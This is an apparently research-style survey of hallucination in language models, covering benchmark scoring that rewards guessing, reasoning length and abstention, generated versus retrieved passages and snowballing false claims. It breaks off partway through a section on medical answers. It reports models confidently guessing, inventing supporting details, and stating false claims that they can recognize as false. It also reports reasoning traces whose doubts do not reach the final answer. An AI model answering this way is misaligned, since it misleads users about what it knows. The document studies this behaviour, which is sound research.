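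Newer models answer many more questions correctly, but the most accurate one still doesn't have the best net score. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (October 2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46, which implies about 22 wrong answers per 100 questions. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, which implies about 59 right answers and 5 wrong ones per 100 questions.

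A low hallucination rate means little without the model's accuracy, because any model, however little it knows, can get a low rate by declining nearly everything it can't answer. On an earlier 2026 leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate (1%).

### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination persists partly because most tests reward it. Under accuracy grading, a right answer scores one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero. A guess with probability *p* of being right scores *p* points on average, so a model that always guesses when unsure will outscore an otherwise identical model that says "I don't know."

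Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Developers who choose and tune models by these scores will tend to get models that guess. The same problem applies to choosing a prompting method. If asking for background knowledge only made a model guess more often, a test of accuracy would still show an improvement.

Their remedy is to penalize wrong answers and tell the model the penalty in the prompt. For a chosen confidence threshold *t*, a wrong answer costs *t* / (1 − *t*) points. The expected score for answering is then

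*p* − (1 − *p*) · *t* / (1 − *t*)

which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs three points. In the invented example, the new attempts were right 40% of the time, so writing background raises the score only if the threshold is below 40%, or equivalently if a wrong answer costs less than two thirds of a point.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested how the choice of score affects a simple method of reducing hallucination. A model answered each of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions twice and abstained if it judged that its two answers disagreed. The percentages of wrong answers below are calculated from the published scores.

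| Model | Right, normally | Right, with the check | Wrong, normally | Wrong, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 61 | 28 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 42 | 44 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 36 | 47 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 34 | 30 | 20 |

The check removed between a third and two thirds of the wrong answers but lowered the accuracy of all four models. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the method beat the normal answers at every penalty tested, including zero, where the model picked the better of its two answers and did not abstain.

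The incentive argument explains why models guess, but better scoring may not be enough to prevent false answers without also losing many right ones. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, argue that models can't tell their right answers from their wrong ones well enough. In their simulation of a model with a typical level of this ability, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the right answers. They would count only confident errors as hallucinations, so that a model could offer an uncertain answer as a guess. The labels correct, incorrect and not attempted don't distinguish confident errors from wrong answers offered as guesses.

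### The same models with reasoning on and off

The most useful comparisons of answers with and without self-written text come from models whose reasoning can be turned off or nearly off. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng tested six such models on 800 SimpleQA questions. Each cell below shows the percentage without reasoning, then with a modest amount.

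| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1 → 41.4 | 24.5 → 14.9 | 55.4 → 43.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0 → 22.1 | 82.4 → 40.6 | 2.6 → 37.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6 → 22.4 | 29.1 → 48.1 | 58.3 → 29.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0 → 25.9 | 37.5 → 46.3 | 39.5 → 27.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8 → 3.3 | 77.1 → 30.0 | 19.1 → 66.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0 → 3.4 | 48.6 → 33.1 | 47.4 → 63.5 |

Reasoning reduced wrong answers for four models and increased them for two. GPT-5 improved on every measure, with twice as many right answers and fewer wrong ones. The Qwen models also gave far fewer wrong answers, but their accuracy fell slightly, so they improved by declining more often, not by recalling more.

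Gemini 2.5 Flash looks much more like the invented example. With reasoning, it declined half as many questions, so its accuracy rose by about 10 points and its rate of wrong answers by about 19. About 70% of its attempts were wrong without reasoning and 68% with it, so they did not become less reliable.

On FRAMES, a set of questions that often need several facts, GPT-5's right answers rose from 14.6% to 64.9% and its wrong answers from 10.4% to 15.4%. A user would see more false answers in total but could trust each answer much more, because the share of attempted answers that were wrong fell from 42% to 19%. Whether hallucination rose or fell therefore depends on whether it is measured over all questions or only over attempted ones.

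Comparisons across rows of the table are unreliable because the instructions differed between models. Zhao and colleagues told most models to answer only if sure, but left this instruction out for GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 because it made them decline more than 80% of questions. They also told Claude Sonnet 4 to use its whole reasoning allowance when reasoning was on, so turning reasoning on changed both the prompt and the length of the trace.

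### Longer reasoning and the willingness to answer

Zhao and colleagues also varied the length of the reasoning in 14 models. For most of them, longer reasoning did not consistently raise accuracy, and it often increased wrong answers. On SimpleQA, wrong answers rose by 9 points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, more than 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b as their reasoning grew at least eightfold in length. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash also gave more wrong answers with longer reasoning on *SimpleQA Verified* (2025).

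Most of these new errors came from questions that the model had previously declined (95% for gpt-oss-20b on SimpleQA). In one trace, the question was when the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence had honored a researcher. The model declined to answer after little reasoning, but with more reasoning it went from "maybe in 2005" to giving 2005 with fair confidence, which was wrong, and supported the date with invented details.

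Longer reasoning had the opposite effect on two models. The rate of wrong answers on SimpleQA fell by 4.4 percentage points for Grok-3 mini and by 12 points for a small DeepSeek model. But about nine in ten of the errors that disappeared became abstentions, not right answers. Whether wrong answers rose or fell, the main change was in how often a model answered.

Voting had a more consistent effect. Taking a majority vote over 15 attempts reduced wrong answers for all five models that Zhao and colleagues tested, by 8 points for GPT-5 mini. Accuracy mostly stayed about the same. For four of the models, most of the removed errors again became abstentions. Voting over generated passages may have had a similar benefit in the 2022 studies, but they reported only accuracy.

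Zhao and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why self-written text can't keep adding right answers. Let *A* be the correct answer to a question *q*, *M* the trained model and *R* its final reply. However much text the model writes on the way, that text comes from *M*, so

*I*(*A*; *R* | *q*) ≤ *I*(*A*; *M* | *q*)

where *I* stands for mutual information. The reply can't reveal more about the answer than the model's weights do. If all *m* possible answers are equally likely, the chance of an error is at least

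1 − (*I*(*A*; *M* | *q*) + log 2) / log *m*

For a birthday about which the weights contain nothing, *m* is 365 and the bound is 88%. (The actual error rate of a blind guess would be over 99%, so the bound is loose.)

A limit on accuracy also sets a minimum number of wrong answers when a model attempts more questions than it can get right. If a model can get at most 50 of 100 questions right and attempts 90, at least 40 of its answers must be wrong. The limit matters most for facts that the weights don't contain, and much less for facts that they contain but the model fails to recall.

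Kalai and colleagues estimate how often models should get unrecoverable facts of this kind wrong. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there only once, a model should give a wrong date for at least about 20% of birthdays after pretraining. Later training can teach it to decline instead. If the model wrote background text about a person whose birthday appeared only once, it would probably invent that too, and the text might make it less likely to decline.

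Text from outside the model doesn't have the same limit. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini 200 questions about hard-to-find information, with and without a search tool. With search, longer reasoning raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without search, longer reasoning didn't change accuracy, and wrong answers rose by more than 10 percentage points.

### Questions that no amount of recall can answer

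Another way to test willingness is to ask questions that have no definite answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects more than 35,000 of them from 20 datasets. In one, an owner gives a drug dose per kilogram and asks how much to give a dog, without saying what the dog weighs. The right response is to ask for the weight or decline to give an amount.

Kirichenko and colleagues compared two models trained to reason with the ordinary models they were built from. On questions where a model should abstain, the reasoning models did so 24% less often on average, even in mathematics and science, and they often made up the missing information. Their traces expressed more uncertainty than their final answers, which suggests that uncertainty written in a trace doesn't always affect the answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that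 reasoning models represent internally that a problem has no solution, but don't state this in their answers.

The extra training alone could explain this difference, even if the text itself had no effect. To separate the effect of the text from that of the training, Kirichenko and colleagues cut off the reasoning of one model, s1.1, at lengths from 512 to 4,096 tokens. More reasoning improved its accuracy, but its ability to abstain stayed the same on one set of unanswerable mathematics problems and got worse on another. A similar test of OpenAI's o1 had mixed results. Instructions that described when to abstain helped both ordinary and reasoning models.

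Results from newer models are less one-sided. In *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026), a test of psychiatric diagnosis, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered too early in 24.2% of the cases that lacked enough information. The rate fell to 18.9% with up to 128 tokens of reasoning, then rose to 23.2% with up to 2,048. *HalluWorld* (2026) asked questions about small simulated worlds, so it didn't test factual recall. GPT-5.5's hallucination rate stayed between 4.8% and 5.0% with reasoning off and at three levels of reasoning effort, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose from 7.2% without reasoning to about 8% with it.

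Some older evidence also suggests that reasoning makes models more cautious. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, published with the benchmark in 2024, reports that o1-preview and o1-mini declined more questions than GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. OpenAI suggests that the o1 models used reasoning to recognize gaps in their knowledge. But the models were trained separately, so other differences in training could also explain the result.

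### Reasoning against learned associations

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tested whether reasoning can overcome a misleading association from training. They wrote 2,925 questions that each named two similar scientists and gave a description that fitted both, followed by a fact that ruled one out. For example, a model asked to identify a physicist who did *not* formulate special relativity should choose Enrico Fermi over Albert Einstein, but the phrase "special relativity" might lead it to choose Einstein anyway.

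The researchers also asked about the decisive fact separately for each scientist, to see whether the model knew it. The table gives the percentage of wrong choices with less and more reasoning. For DeepSeek, these are an ordinary version and a reasoning version.

| Model | All questions, less | All questions, more | Both facts known, less | Both facts known, more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9 | 6.2 | 19.0 | 2.6 |
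| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.2 | 10.6 | 34.5 | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.8 | 10.3 | 7.9 | 6.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.5 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

Claude and DeepSeek made far fewer errors with more reasoning, including on questions where they already knew both facts. When Hu and colleagues put both scientists' profiles in the prompt, errors disappeared in six of the eight set-ups and were at most 3.4% in the others. This suggests having the relevant facts in the input helps a model use them, at least if they are true. But the profiles were based on Wikipedia, and a model might not write equally good ones for itself.

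Learned associations may explain the errors, but Hu and colleagues couldn't examine the models' training data to confirm this. A simple preference for famous names wouldn't explain them, since every model made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one. Gemini's error rates may be low partly because it helped write the questions.

Hu and colleagues call the wrong choices hallucinations, but the models had to choose one of two names and couldn't decline. The results are good evidence that reasoning can correct false answers, but they can't show whether it also leads a model to answer when it should decline.

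### What remains unmeasured for knowledge prompts

None of the studies found for this report counted wrong answers and abstentions separately, both with and without an explicit request for background knowledge. We therefore don't know whether such a request makes a model more willing to answer. Results from reasoning models show that text a model writes for itself can make it more or less willing to answer. Those results may not apply to background passages, because a reasoning trace often contains doubts and rejected answers, while a generated passage usually reads like an encyclopedia entry.

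The wording of the best-known prompts probably encourages models to answer. RECITE's examples include a statement that a Wikipedia paragraph contains the answer, and GenRead's second prompt calls for a reply of just one entity. Neither includes an option for the model to say that the passage might be wrong or that it doesn't know.

A direct test would run the same model with and without a request for background, give it the same permission to decline both times, and report correct answers, wrong answers and refusals separately. A third condition, with filler of the same length in place of the background, would show whether the facts themselves affect how often the model answers. Researchers could then repeat the test with refusals forbidden. Any remaining gain in accuracy could not come from attempting more questions, so it would be better evidence of improved recall.

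## What happens to the answer when the generated knowledge is wrong

A model that writes its own background gains some right answers from true statements and loses others to false ones. Its overall accuracy is the average of its accuracy with true and with false knowledge, weighted by how often each occurs:

accuracy = *s* · *T* + (1 − *s*) · *F*

Here *s* is the share of questions for which the generated knowledge is true, *T* is the accuracy with true knowledge and *F* the accuracy with false knowledge. If the model gets *N* right without any added knowledge, the method breaks even when

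*s* = (*N* − *F*) / (*T* − *F*)

Suppose a model gets 80% of questions right on its own, 90% with true knowledge and 40% with false knowledge. Generated knowledge then improves accuracy only if more than (80 − 40) / (90 − 40), or 80%, of it is true. If 90% is true, accuracy rises to 85%, but if only 70% is true, it falls to 75%. The threshold is high because a false statement lowers accuracy by 40 points and a true one raises it by only 10, so it takes four true statements to offset one false one. The threshold is lower for a weaker model. If the model got only 50% right on its own and the other figures stayed the same, it would break even with 20% of the knowledge true.

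The RECITE results for UL2 on TriviaQA allow a rough estimate with real numbers: about 49% right without a passage, 81% with a passage that contained the answer and 21% with one that did not. To break even, about 46% of the passages had to contain the answer. The average accuracy of a single attempt (45.7%) implies that only about 41% did, which explains why one recitation did slightly worse than none. (A passage that contains the answer can still be false in other ways, so this is only an approximation.)

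*Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham and Tran, 2026) proves the same relation for any reader that follows a fixed rule about whether to trust its context. Its score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Pham and Tran tested a recent model, Qwen3.5-35B, with facts from a knowledge graph, some of which they had made false. Without these facts, the model answered 43.4% of questions correctly and 44.6% incorrectly, a score of about −1. Methods that mostly followed the supplied facts scored between 64 and 72 when the facts were right, and between −57 and −74 when they were wrong. On these figures, at least roughly half of the facts have to be right for such a method to score better than the model alone.

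The formula is arithmetically correct, but it can mislead readers about what causes the wrong answers. A generator mostly writes false statements about things the model knows poorly, and the model might have got those questions wrong anyway. In the invented example, the model might get only 50% of those questions right without any generated knowledge. The false knowledge would then lower its accuracy on them by 10 points, not 40. Any study that compares answers after true and false knowledge has to account for the difficulty of the questions, or it will overestimate the harm done by the false statements.

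### Statements that changed an answer

In their 2021 study of generated knowledge prompting, Liu and colleagues asked two experts in language processing to rate a sample of GPT-3's statements, up to 50 each from NumerSense and QASC. Every statement had changed T5's answer from wrong to right or from right to wrong, and the raters did not know which.

The raters judged 83% of the statements to be factually correct, 72% to be helpful and 13% to be harmful. They counted a statement as harmful if it contradicted the right answer or supported a wrong one. The instructions included the example "A game of chess has two outcomes", which is harmful because the right answer to the question is three.

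Of the statements that misled T5 and that the raters considered harmful, 86% were false, while 95% of those that corrected T5 and that the raters considered helpful were true. Liu and colleagues conclude that making the knowledge more factual is a promising way to make it more helpful.

But false statements explain only part of the damage. The raters judged 39% of the misleading statements harmful, 21% helpful and 40% neutral. The published percentages imply that about 30 of every 100 rated statements had misled T5, and that at least about half of those were true. The method's maximum rule probably contributed to this.

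The 83% covers only statements that produced the highest confidence among up to 20 and also changed the outcome, so it doesn't estimate how often GPT-3 wrote the truth. The sample excludes false statements that didn't affect T5's answer and true ones that only confirmed it. Liu and colleagues also looked at statements that T5 had not used and found them slightly less factual. The 83% therefore can't be used for *s* in the break-even formula. The 86% is also imprecise, since it seems to rest on about a dozen statements and the two raters agreed only moderately.

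### False facts in reasoning traces

Gekhman and colleagues ran a much larger audit, checking the facts in the reasoning traces from their factual priming experiments. Gemini-2.5-Flash had written 100 traces for each question. The researchers asked the same model, now with web search, whether each fact in every trace was correct. It could leave vague statements unjudged. People checked a small sample of its definite verdicts and found that nearly all were right.

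Gekhman and colleagues called a trace clean if all of its facts were correct and hallucinated if at least one was false. They left out traces that contained no facts or whose facts the checker could not verify. The table shows the percentage of each kind of trace that led to a correct answer.

| Benchmark | Clean traces | Traces with a false fact |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA-Verified | 41.4 | 26.4 |
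| EntityQuestions | 71.1 | 32.2 |

These figures combine traces from easy and hard questions, which could create a large gap in accuracy even if false facts did no harm. For example, an easy question might have 90 clean traces and 10 hallucinated ones, with the model right 90% of the time in both groups. A hard question might have 10 clean traces and 90 hallucinated ones, with the model right 10% of the time in both groups. Across the two questions, 82% of the clean traces would lead to a right answer, but only 18% of the hallucinated ones would.

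To control for difficulty, Gekhman and colleagues compared clean and hallucinated traces for the same question. They used only questions with at least ten traces of each kind, and dropped those the model always or never got right. They plotted each question as a point, with accuracy after clean traces on the horizontal axis and after hallucinated traces on the vertical axis. If false facts made no difference, the points would lie around a line with a slope of 1. The fitted lines had slopes of 0.84 on SimpleQA-Verified and 0.86 on EntityQuestions.

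If the lines pass close to zero, a slope of 0.84 means that a question answered correctly 50% of the time after clean traces would be answered correctly about 42% of the time after hallucinated ones. The effect looks much larger in the raw figures, where accuracy after hallucinated traces was 0.64 times the accuracy after clean ones on SimpleQA-Verified and 0.45 times on EntityQuestions. The difference between the slope and these raw ratios suggests that question difficulty explains a good part of the raw gap, especially on EntityQuestions.

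Even the smaller effect is uncertain. Some of the accuracies for clean traces may come from only ten traces, and random error in the horizontal values makes a fitted line flatter, so a slope somewhat below 1 could appear without any real effect. The comparison also can't show whether false facts cause wrong answers, because a model that is already heading towards a wrong answer may write false facts that fit it. To settle this, an experimenter would have to insert a false fact into a clean trace and see whether the answer changed.

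A trace with a false fact can still be better than no trace. On SimpleQA-Verified, the model did better with hallucinated traces than with reasoning off (26.4% against 20.6%), but on EntityQuestions it did worse (32.2% against 45.7%). These percentages come from different mixes of questions, so the comparison is rough. Some benefit could remain because a trace with one false fact usually also contains true ones, and even filler helped this model.

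### Which errors do the damage

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2023) reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Beyond Factuality*. They built CONNER, a set of automatic measures for generated knowledge, and used it to compare passages from FLAN-T5 (a version of T5 trained to follow instructions), LLaMA and ChatGPT with passages that DPR retrieved from Wikipedia. Their tests used 500 questions from Natural Questions and 500 examples from Wizard of Wikipedia, a collection of conversations about Wikipedia topics.

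To measure factuality, a program searched for evidence about each sentence in a passage, and a language model judged whether the evidence supported the sentence. Chen and colleagues also measured "validity", which on Natural Questions means whether the final answer matches the reference answer in meaning. The table gives the Natural Questions results, in percent, for passages written without worked examples.

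| Source of the passage | Factually supported | Valid answers |
|---|---|---|
| DPR, from Wikipedia | 97.78 | 36.86 |
| LLaMA | 94.20 | 42.00 |
| ChatGPT | 83.63 | 43.35 |
| FLAN-T5 | 58.40 | 32.47 |

ChatGPT's passages were less factual than the retrieved ones but led to more valid answers. Chen and colleagues conclude from results like this that lower factuality "does not significantly hinder downstream tasks", and that relevance and coherence matter more than small factual mistakes.

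The evidence doesn't fully support this conclusion. Retrieved and generated passages differ in many ways, and the retrieved ones were often irrelevant. For a question about rain with a high concentration of acids, DPR returned a passage about ice pellets, which led to the answer "icy rain". A true but irrelevant passage can easily be worse than a relevant one with a few mistakes, but that doesn't mean the mistakes are harmless. Of the three generators, FLAN-T5 wrote by far the least factual passages, and they led to the worst answers.

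Chen and colleagues also found that a passage's factuality correlated with the validity of the answer. They measured this with Somers' D, which runs from −1 to 1. A value of 0.15 means roughly that, when two passages differ in factuality, the more factual one leads to the more valid answer 15 percentage points more often than the less factual one does. The table shows how strongly two qualities of a passage correlated with the answer's validity.

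| Passages and benchmark | Factuality | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Generated, Natural Questions | 0.15 | −0.02 |
| Generated, Wizard of Wikipedia | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Retrieved, Natural Questions | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| Retrieved, Wizard of Wikipedia | −0.01 | −0.06 |

For generated passages, factuality correlated more strongly with validity than any other quality Chen and colleagues measured, and both correlations were statistically significant. Factuality hardly mattered for retrieved passages, probably because nearly all of them were factual. In the body of the paper, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that false generated knowledge does hinder the answers.

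Still, correlations of 0.15 and 0.24 are weak, partly because an overall factuality score gives the same weight to errors that matter and errors that don't. When asked who wrote the song "The Glory of Love", LLaMA produced a passage that correctly named Billy Hill but got a less important detail wrong, and the answer was still right. FLAN-T5's passage wrongly named Irving Berlin as the composer, and the answer repeated the error. Chen and colleagues use these cases to show that errors in non-critical details have little effect on the answer, but the cases also show that an error in the critical detail can make the answer wrong.

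Chen and colleagues also found that LLaMA's passages were less reliable on rarely viewed Wikipedia topics and that its error rate rose with the number of sentences, so short passages seem safer than long ones. Adding worked examples to the prompt lowered LLaMA's factuality on Natural Questions from 94.2% to 89.0%, apparently because the examples were long and led the model to write more.

### How one false statement leads to another

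Long passages may contain more errors partly because a model tends to stay consistent with what it has already written. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, tested this with ChatGPT and GPT-4. They wrote 1,500 yes-or-no questions of three kinds: whether a number is prime, whether any US senator from a certain state attended a certain college, and whether a list of flights connects two cities.

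Both models began their reply with "yes" or "no" more than 95% of the time, before giving any explanation. They were usually wrong, with an average accuracy of 39.9% for ChatGPT and 16.6% for GPT-4. They then justified the wrong answer with a false claim. GPT-4, for example, stated that 9677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745. (In fact, 13 × 745 is 9685.)

Zhang and colleagues then asked the same model about each false claim in a new conversation, for example whether 9677 is divisible by 13. GPT-4 recognized 87% of its own false claims as wrong, and ChatGPT recognized 67%. The models seem to have had the knowledge to avoid most of these errors. Zhang and colleagues call this hallucination snowballing, because an early mistake leads to further mistakes that the model would not otherwise make.

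They attribute this to two features of the questions. First, the models commit to an answer in the first word, and anything they write next has to fit that word to be coherent. Second, the problems take several steps to solve, which a language model can't carry out while producing a single word, so the first word is often a guess. The second feature makes the questions unusual and explains why such strong models did so badly on them.

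All the claims in the recognition test were false, so a model that tended to answer "no" would also have scored well. The result is more convincing for arithmetic, where the models could work out the right answer, than for facts about senators.

In generated knowledge prompting, the model answers last, which should help keep it from committing to an answer too early. When Zhang and colleagues had models reason first by adding "Let's think step by step" to the questions, the models got none of the senator questions wrong, at most 10% of the prime number questions and at most 30% of the flight questions.

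A model that writes out background knowledge before answering can commit to a false fact in that knowledge. In one flight problem, ChatGPT wrote that there were three flights out of a city when there were only two. It then chose the flight that did not exist, although it could say in a separate conversation that the flight was not on the list. In about 95% of the cases where GPT-4 still gave a wrong answer after thinking step by step, it had made a false claim that it could recognize as false in a separate conversation.

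*Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (Hu, Hu et al., 2026) found a similar pattern in small reasoning models. The study tested two 4-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 on 2,500 problems. When an answer was wrong, a larger Qwen3 model located the first hallucinated step. If that step contained a factual error, the larger model turned it into a separate question for the small model. In nearly 70% of the cases with a hallucination, the small model stated a fact wrongly in its reasoning but answered correctly when asked about it separately. Much less often, the model lacked the knowledge.

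Hu and colleagues attribute these errors to interference from the preceding text. That is plausible, but the separate question also gave the model a second attempt, with the relevant point already identified and clearly worded. A model that usually gets a fact right would often succeed on a second attempt even if the earlier text had no effect. Asking the separate question several times would show how much of the 70% is due to chance.

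Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured how errors follow one another in long factual answers, which resemble generated background passages. In Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, a false claim made the next claim more likely to be false, by a factor of 1.08 in the smallest model and 1.71 in the largest.

The larger models were still more accurate. After a true claim, the next claim was false 74% of the time for the smallest model and 29% for the largest. Multiplying by the ratios gives rates of about 80% and 50% after a false claim. The smallest model's ratio couldn't have been higher than 1.35, because its rate would then have passed 100%. But the increase in percentage points was also greater for the largest model, at about 21 compared with 6.

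Some of this clustering may come from the difficulty of the subject, as in the audit of traces. Chakrabarti tried to control for this by using only answers that contained both true and false claims, but a single answer can cover an easy subject in one part and a hard one in another. A second experiment is better evidence that later errors are preventable. Chakrabarti compared each model with a stronger one while it was writing, and made the model less likely to choose words on which the two disagreed unusually strongly. This removed 35–74% of the false claims in the rest of the answer, but the stronger model was involved at every step and may have contributed some of its own knowledge.

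False statements can also become harder to spot as they pass from model to model. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) studied a chain in which several models in turn rework a piece of text. A false claim starts as a plain statement that anyone could check and ends as part of a polished conclusion. GPT-4o's detection rate for these claims fell by 21.1 percentage points over four stages, and 23.7% of them escaped detection entirely. A generator and a reader form a much shorter chain, but the first step is the same, because the reader turns a checkable sentence into an answer that no longer shows where it came from.

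### Generated text against retrieved text

In the GenRead experiments, combining generated and retrieved passages worked better than using either alone. *Blinded by Generated Contexts* (2024) tested which one a model follows when the two conflict.

For each question from Natural Questions and TriviaQA, the researchers retrieved one passage from Wikipedia and had a model write another of about the same length. They first had the model answer the question from each passage separately. They kept a question only if each answer appeared in the passage it came from and exactly one of the two answers was right. Then they gave the model both passages in random order. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the same model wrote the generated passage and answered the question.

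| Model | Natural Questions, only its own passage right | Natural Questions, only the retrieved passage right | TriviaQA, only its own passage right | TriviaQA, only the retrieved passage right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 91.34 | 17.69 | 94.57 | 19.09 |
| GPT-3.5 | 91.85 | 14.94 | 94.14 | 18.52 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion weights | 90.22 | 18.64 | 92.12 | 20.28 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 70.77 | 21.51 | 81.17 | 22.16 |

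GPT-4 answered all of these questions correctly when it was given only the correct retrieved passage. Adding a false passage that GPT-4 had generated reduced its accuracy to below 20%, even though the correct passage was still in the prompt.

GPT-4 had some reason to prefer generated text, because its own passage was right more often than the retrieved one. In the Natural Questions conflicts, the generated passage was right 1,120 times and the retrieved passage 763 times, so a reader that always trusted the generated passage would have been correct in 59.5% of them. Based on the published scores, GPT-4 was correct in about 61.5%. It therefore did barely better than a fixed rule that ignored the content of the passages, and it made little use of the evidence that could have shown which passage was right.

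A model's preference for its own passage can't be mainly due to agreement with what it already believes. The researchers tested this using questions for which the model's answer without any passage differed from the answers in both the generated and retrieved passages. On Natural Questions, when only the retrieved passage was right, GPT-3.5 still chose the answer in its own passage 67.8% of the time. It chose the retrieved answer 12.9% of the time and returned to its original answer in less than 1% of cases. The models also preferred passages that other models had written, though usually less strongly than their own.

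The researchers found better support for two other explanations. One is that generated passages resemble the question more closely. On TriviaQA, a measure of word overlap with the question averaged 0.37 for generated passages and 0.18 for retrieved ones, even though the generated passages in this comparison were all wrong. The preference for generated passages was stronger on questions where this difference was larger. A text that repeats the question's wording usually states its answer directly, as the GenRead passage about Zeus does.

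The other explanation is that generated passages are complete, while retrieved ones are blocks cut from longer articles. The researchers tested this by having the models write longer passages and cutting them to the length of the retrieved ones. They measured preference on a scale from −1 (always the retrieved passage) to 1 (always the generated one). GPT-3.5's preference on Natural Questions fell from 0.75 with complete passages to 0.49 with passages cut at the end of a sentence and 0.48 with passages cut mid-sentence. The preference seems to depend partly on whether the passage completes its thought, but it remained clear even without this advantage.

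*LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024) reports a more favorable result. It compared true passages written by people with false passages written by models, using questions from Natural Questions. A GPT model preferred the true passage 70.3% of the time, and a LLaMA model did so 81.4% of the time.

The type of generated passage may explain the different results. Most of the generated passages in this second study were paraphrases of human ones, so they had no special connection to the question. When the models wrote passages directly from a question and its correct answer, the GPT model strongly preferred its own text, while the LLaMA model was fairly neutral. Generated knowledge is always written for a particular question, so the less favorable result, a preference for generated text, is more relevant to it.

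### Newer models given false text

These conflict experiments all used models from 2024 or earlier, and no direct replication on models from 2025 or 2026 has been found. Two studies from October 2026 tested newer models with false text from other sources.

*PHRBench* (2026) added background text to 460 questions about chemistry, biomedicine, physics and programming. The text was either true or contained a single false element, and it never gave away the answer. Because the researchers supplied the false text, the experiment avoids a problem with audits of self-written facts, where models make more errors on harder questions. However, these false statements may differ from those a model would write.

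The 18 models scored 7.7 percentage points lower on average with false text than with true text. The researchers also classified each response by whether it accepted the false statement, got around it without comment, or corrected it. The table shows the percentages for some of the newer models.

| Model | Right, true text | Right, false text | Accepted it | Got around it | Corrected it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
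| GPT-5.2 | 61.6 | 44.7 | 41 | 55 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.5 | 46.4 | 46 | 43 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.5 | 48.4 | 47 | 33 | 19 |
| Qwen3-235B | 58.2 | 47.4 | 33 | 28 | 39 |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.0 | 43.8 | 47 | 27 | 26 |

GPT-5.2 had the highest accuracy with true text and also the largest drop with false text. *PHRBench* describes a "strong-model trap", in which more capable models are more vulnerable to false context. But a model with more right answers can lose more of them without being more vulnerable. In the Qwen2.5 family, the smallest and largest models lost similar shares of their right answers (16% and 15%). The Qwen3 results seem to support the claim better, since the 8-billion-weight model lost 5% and the largest lost 19%.

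GPT-5.2's low rate of correction may be partly due to its brevity. Its responses to false text averaged only 45 tokens, compared with 415 for Qwen3-235B, and the classification can count a correction only if the model writes it down. Correcting the false statement also did not guarantee a right answer. Qwen3-235B corrected the statement in 39% of its responses, but only 25% of its responses both corrected it and reached the right answer.

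The kind of falsehood also mattered. False statements about the conditions of the task reduced accuracy the most, while with outdated scientific theories, accuracy stayed at about 98% of its original level. This fits the CONNER examples, in which an error changed the answer only when the answer depended on it.

*PHRBench* did not report accuracy without any added text in its main comparison, so its figures can't show how much of the text must be true for the model to do as well as it would without it. Pham and Tran's experiment comes closer to showing the effect of false text, because they knew which questions each model could answer on its own. Their results show that false context can still override knowledge that a 2026 model has. When Qwen3.5-35B received false facts about a question that it could answer alone, it gave the right answer only 8.2% of the time, even though the prompt allowed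 it to use its own knowledge. The figure for Llama-3.1-8B was 12.0%.

Their results also show that generated knowledge can protect against false text. Before answering, the model wrote short notes from its own knowledge and marked whether each one confirmed or contradicted a fact in the context. The reader then received the notes, the context and an estimate of each note's reliability. With this method, Qwen3.5-35B answered 67.0% of the same questions correctly and Llama-3.1-8B answered 32.2%. The advantage disappeared on questions where the model lacked the knowledge.

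## Studies in medicine and in classification

A false sentence in a medical answer can do harm even if the rest of the answer is right, so one group working on medical questions had the model revise its generated knowledge before using it, and counted the false sentences in the final answers.

Ji, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Mitigating Hallucination in Large Language Models via Self-Reflection*, first asked five models medical questions directly and examined 250 of the answers. Some answers were false, such as the claim that Noonan syndrome is not inherited; each child of a person with the condition has a 50% chance of inheriting it. Others were unrelated to the question, such as a reply about vitamin C and smoking to a question about repeat heart surgery in people over 80. The researchers counted both kinds as hallucinations. A third group of answers stayed on the topic but did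 not address the question.

In a sample of 100 answers, the problems tended to occur on topics that books mention less often. This fits the later finding that models are worse at recalling rare facts.

### Three feedback loops for medical answers

Ji and colleagues' method has three loops:

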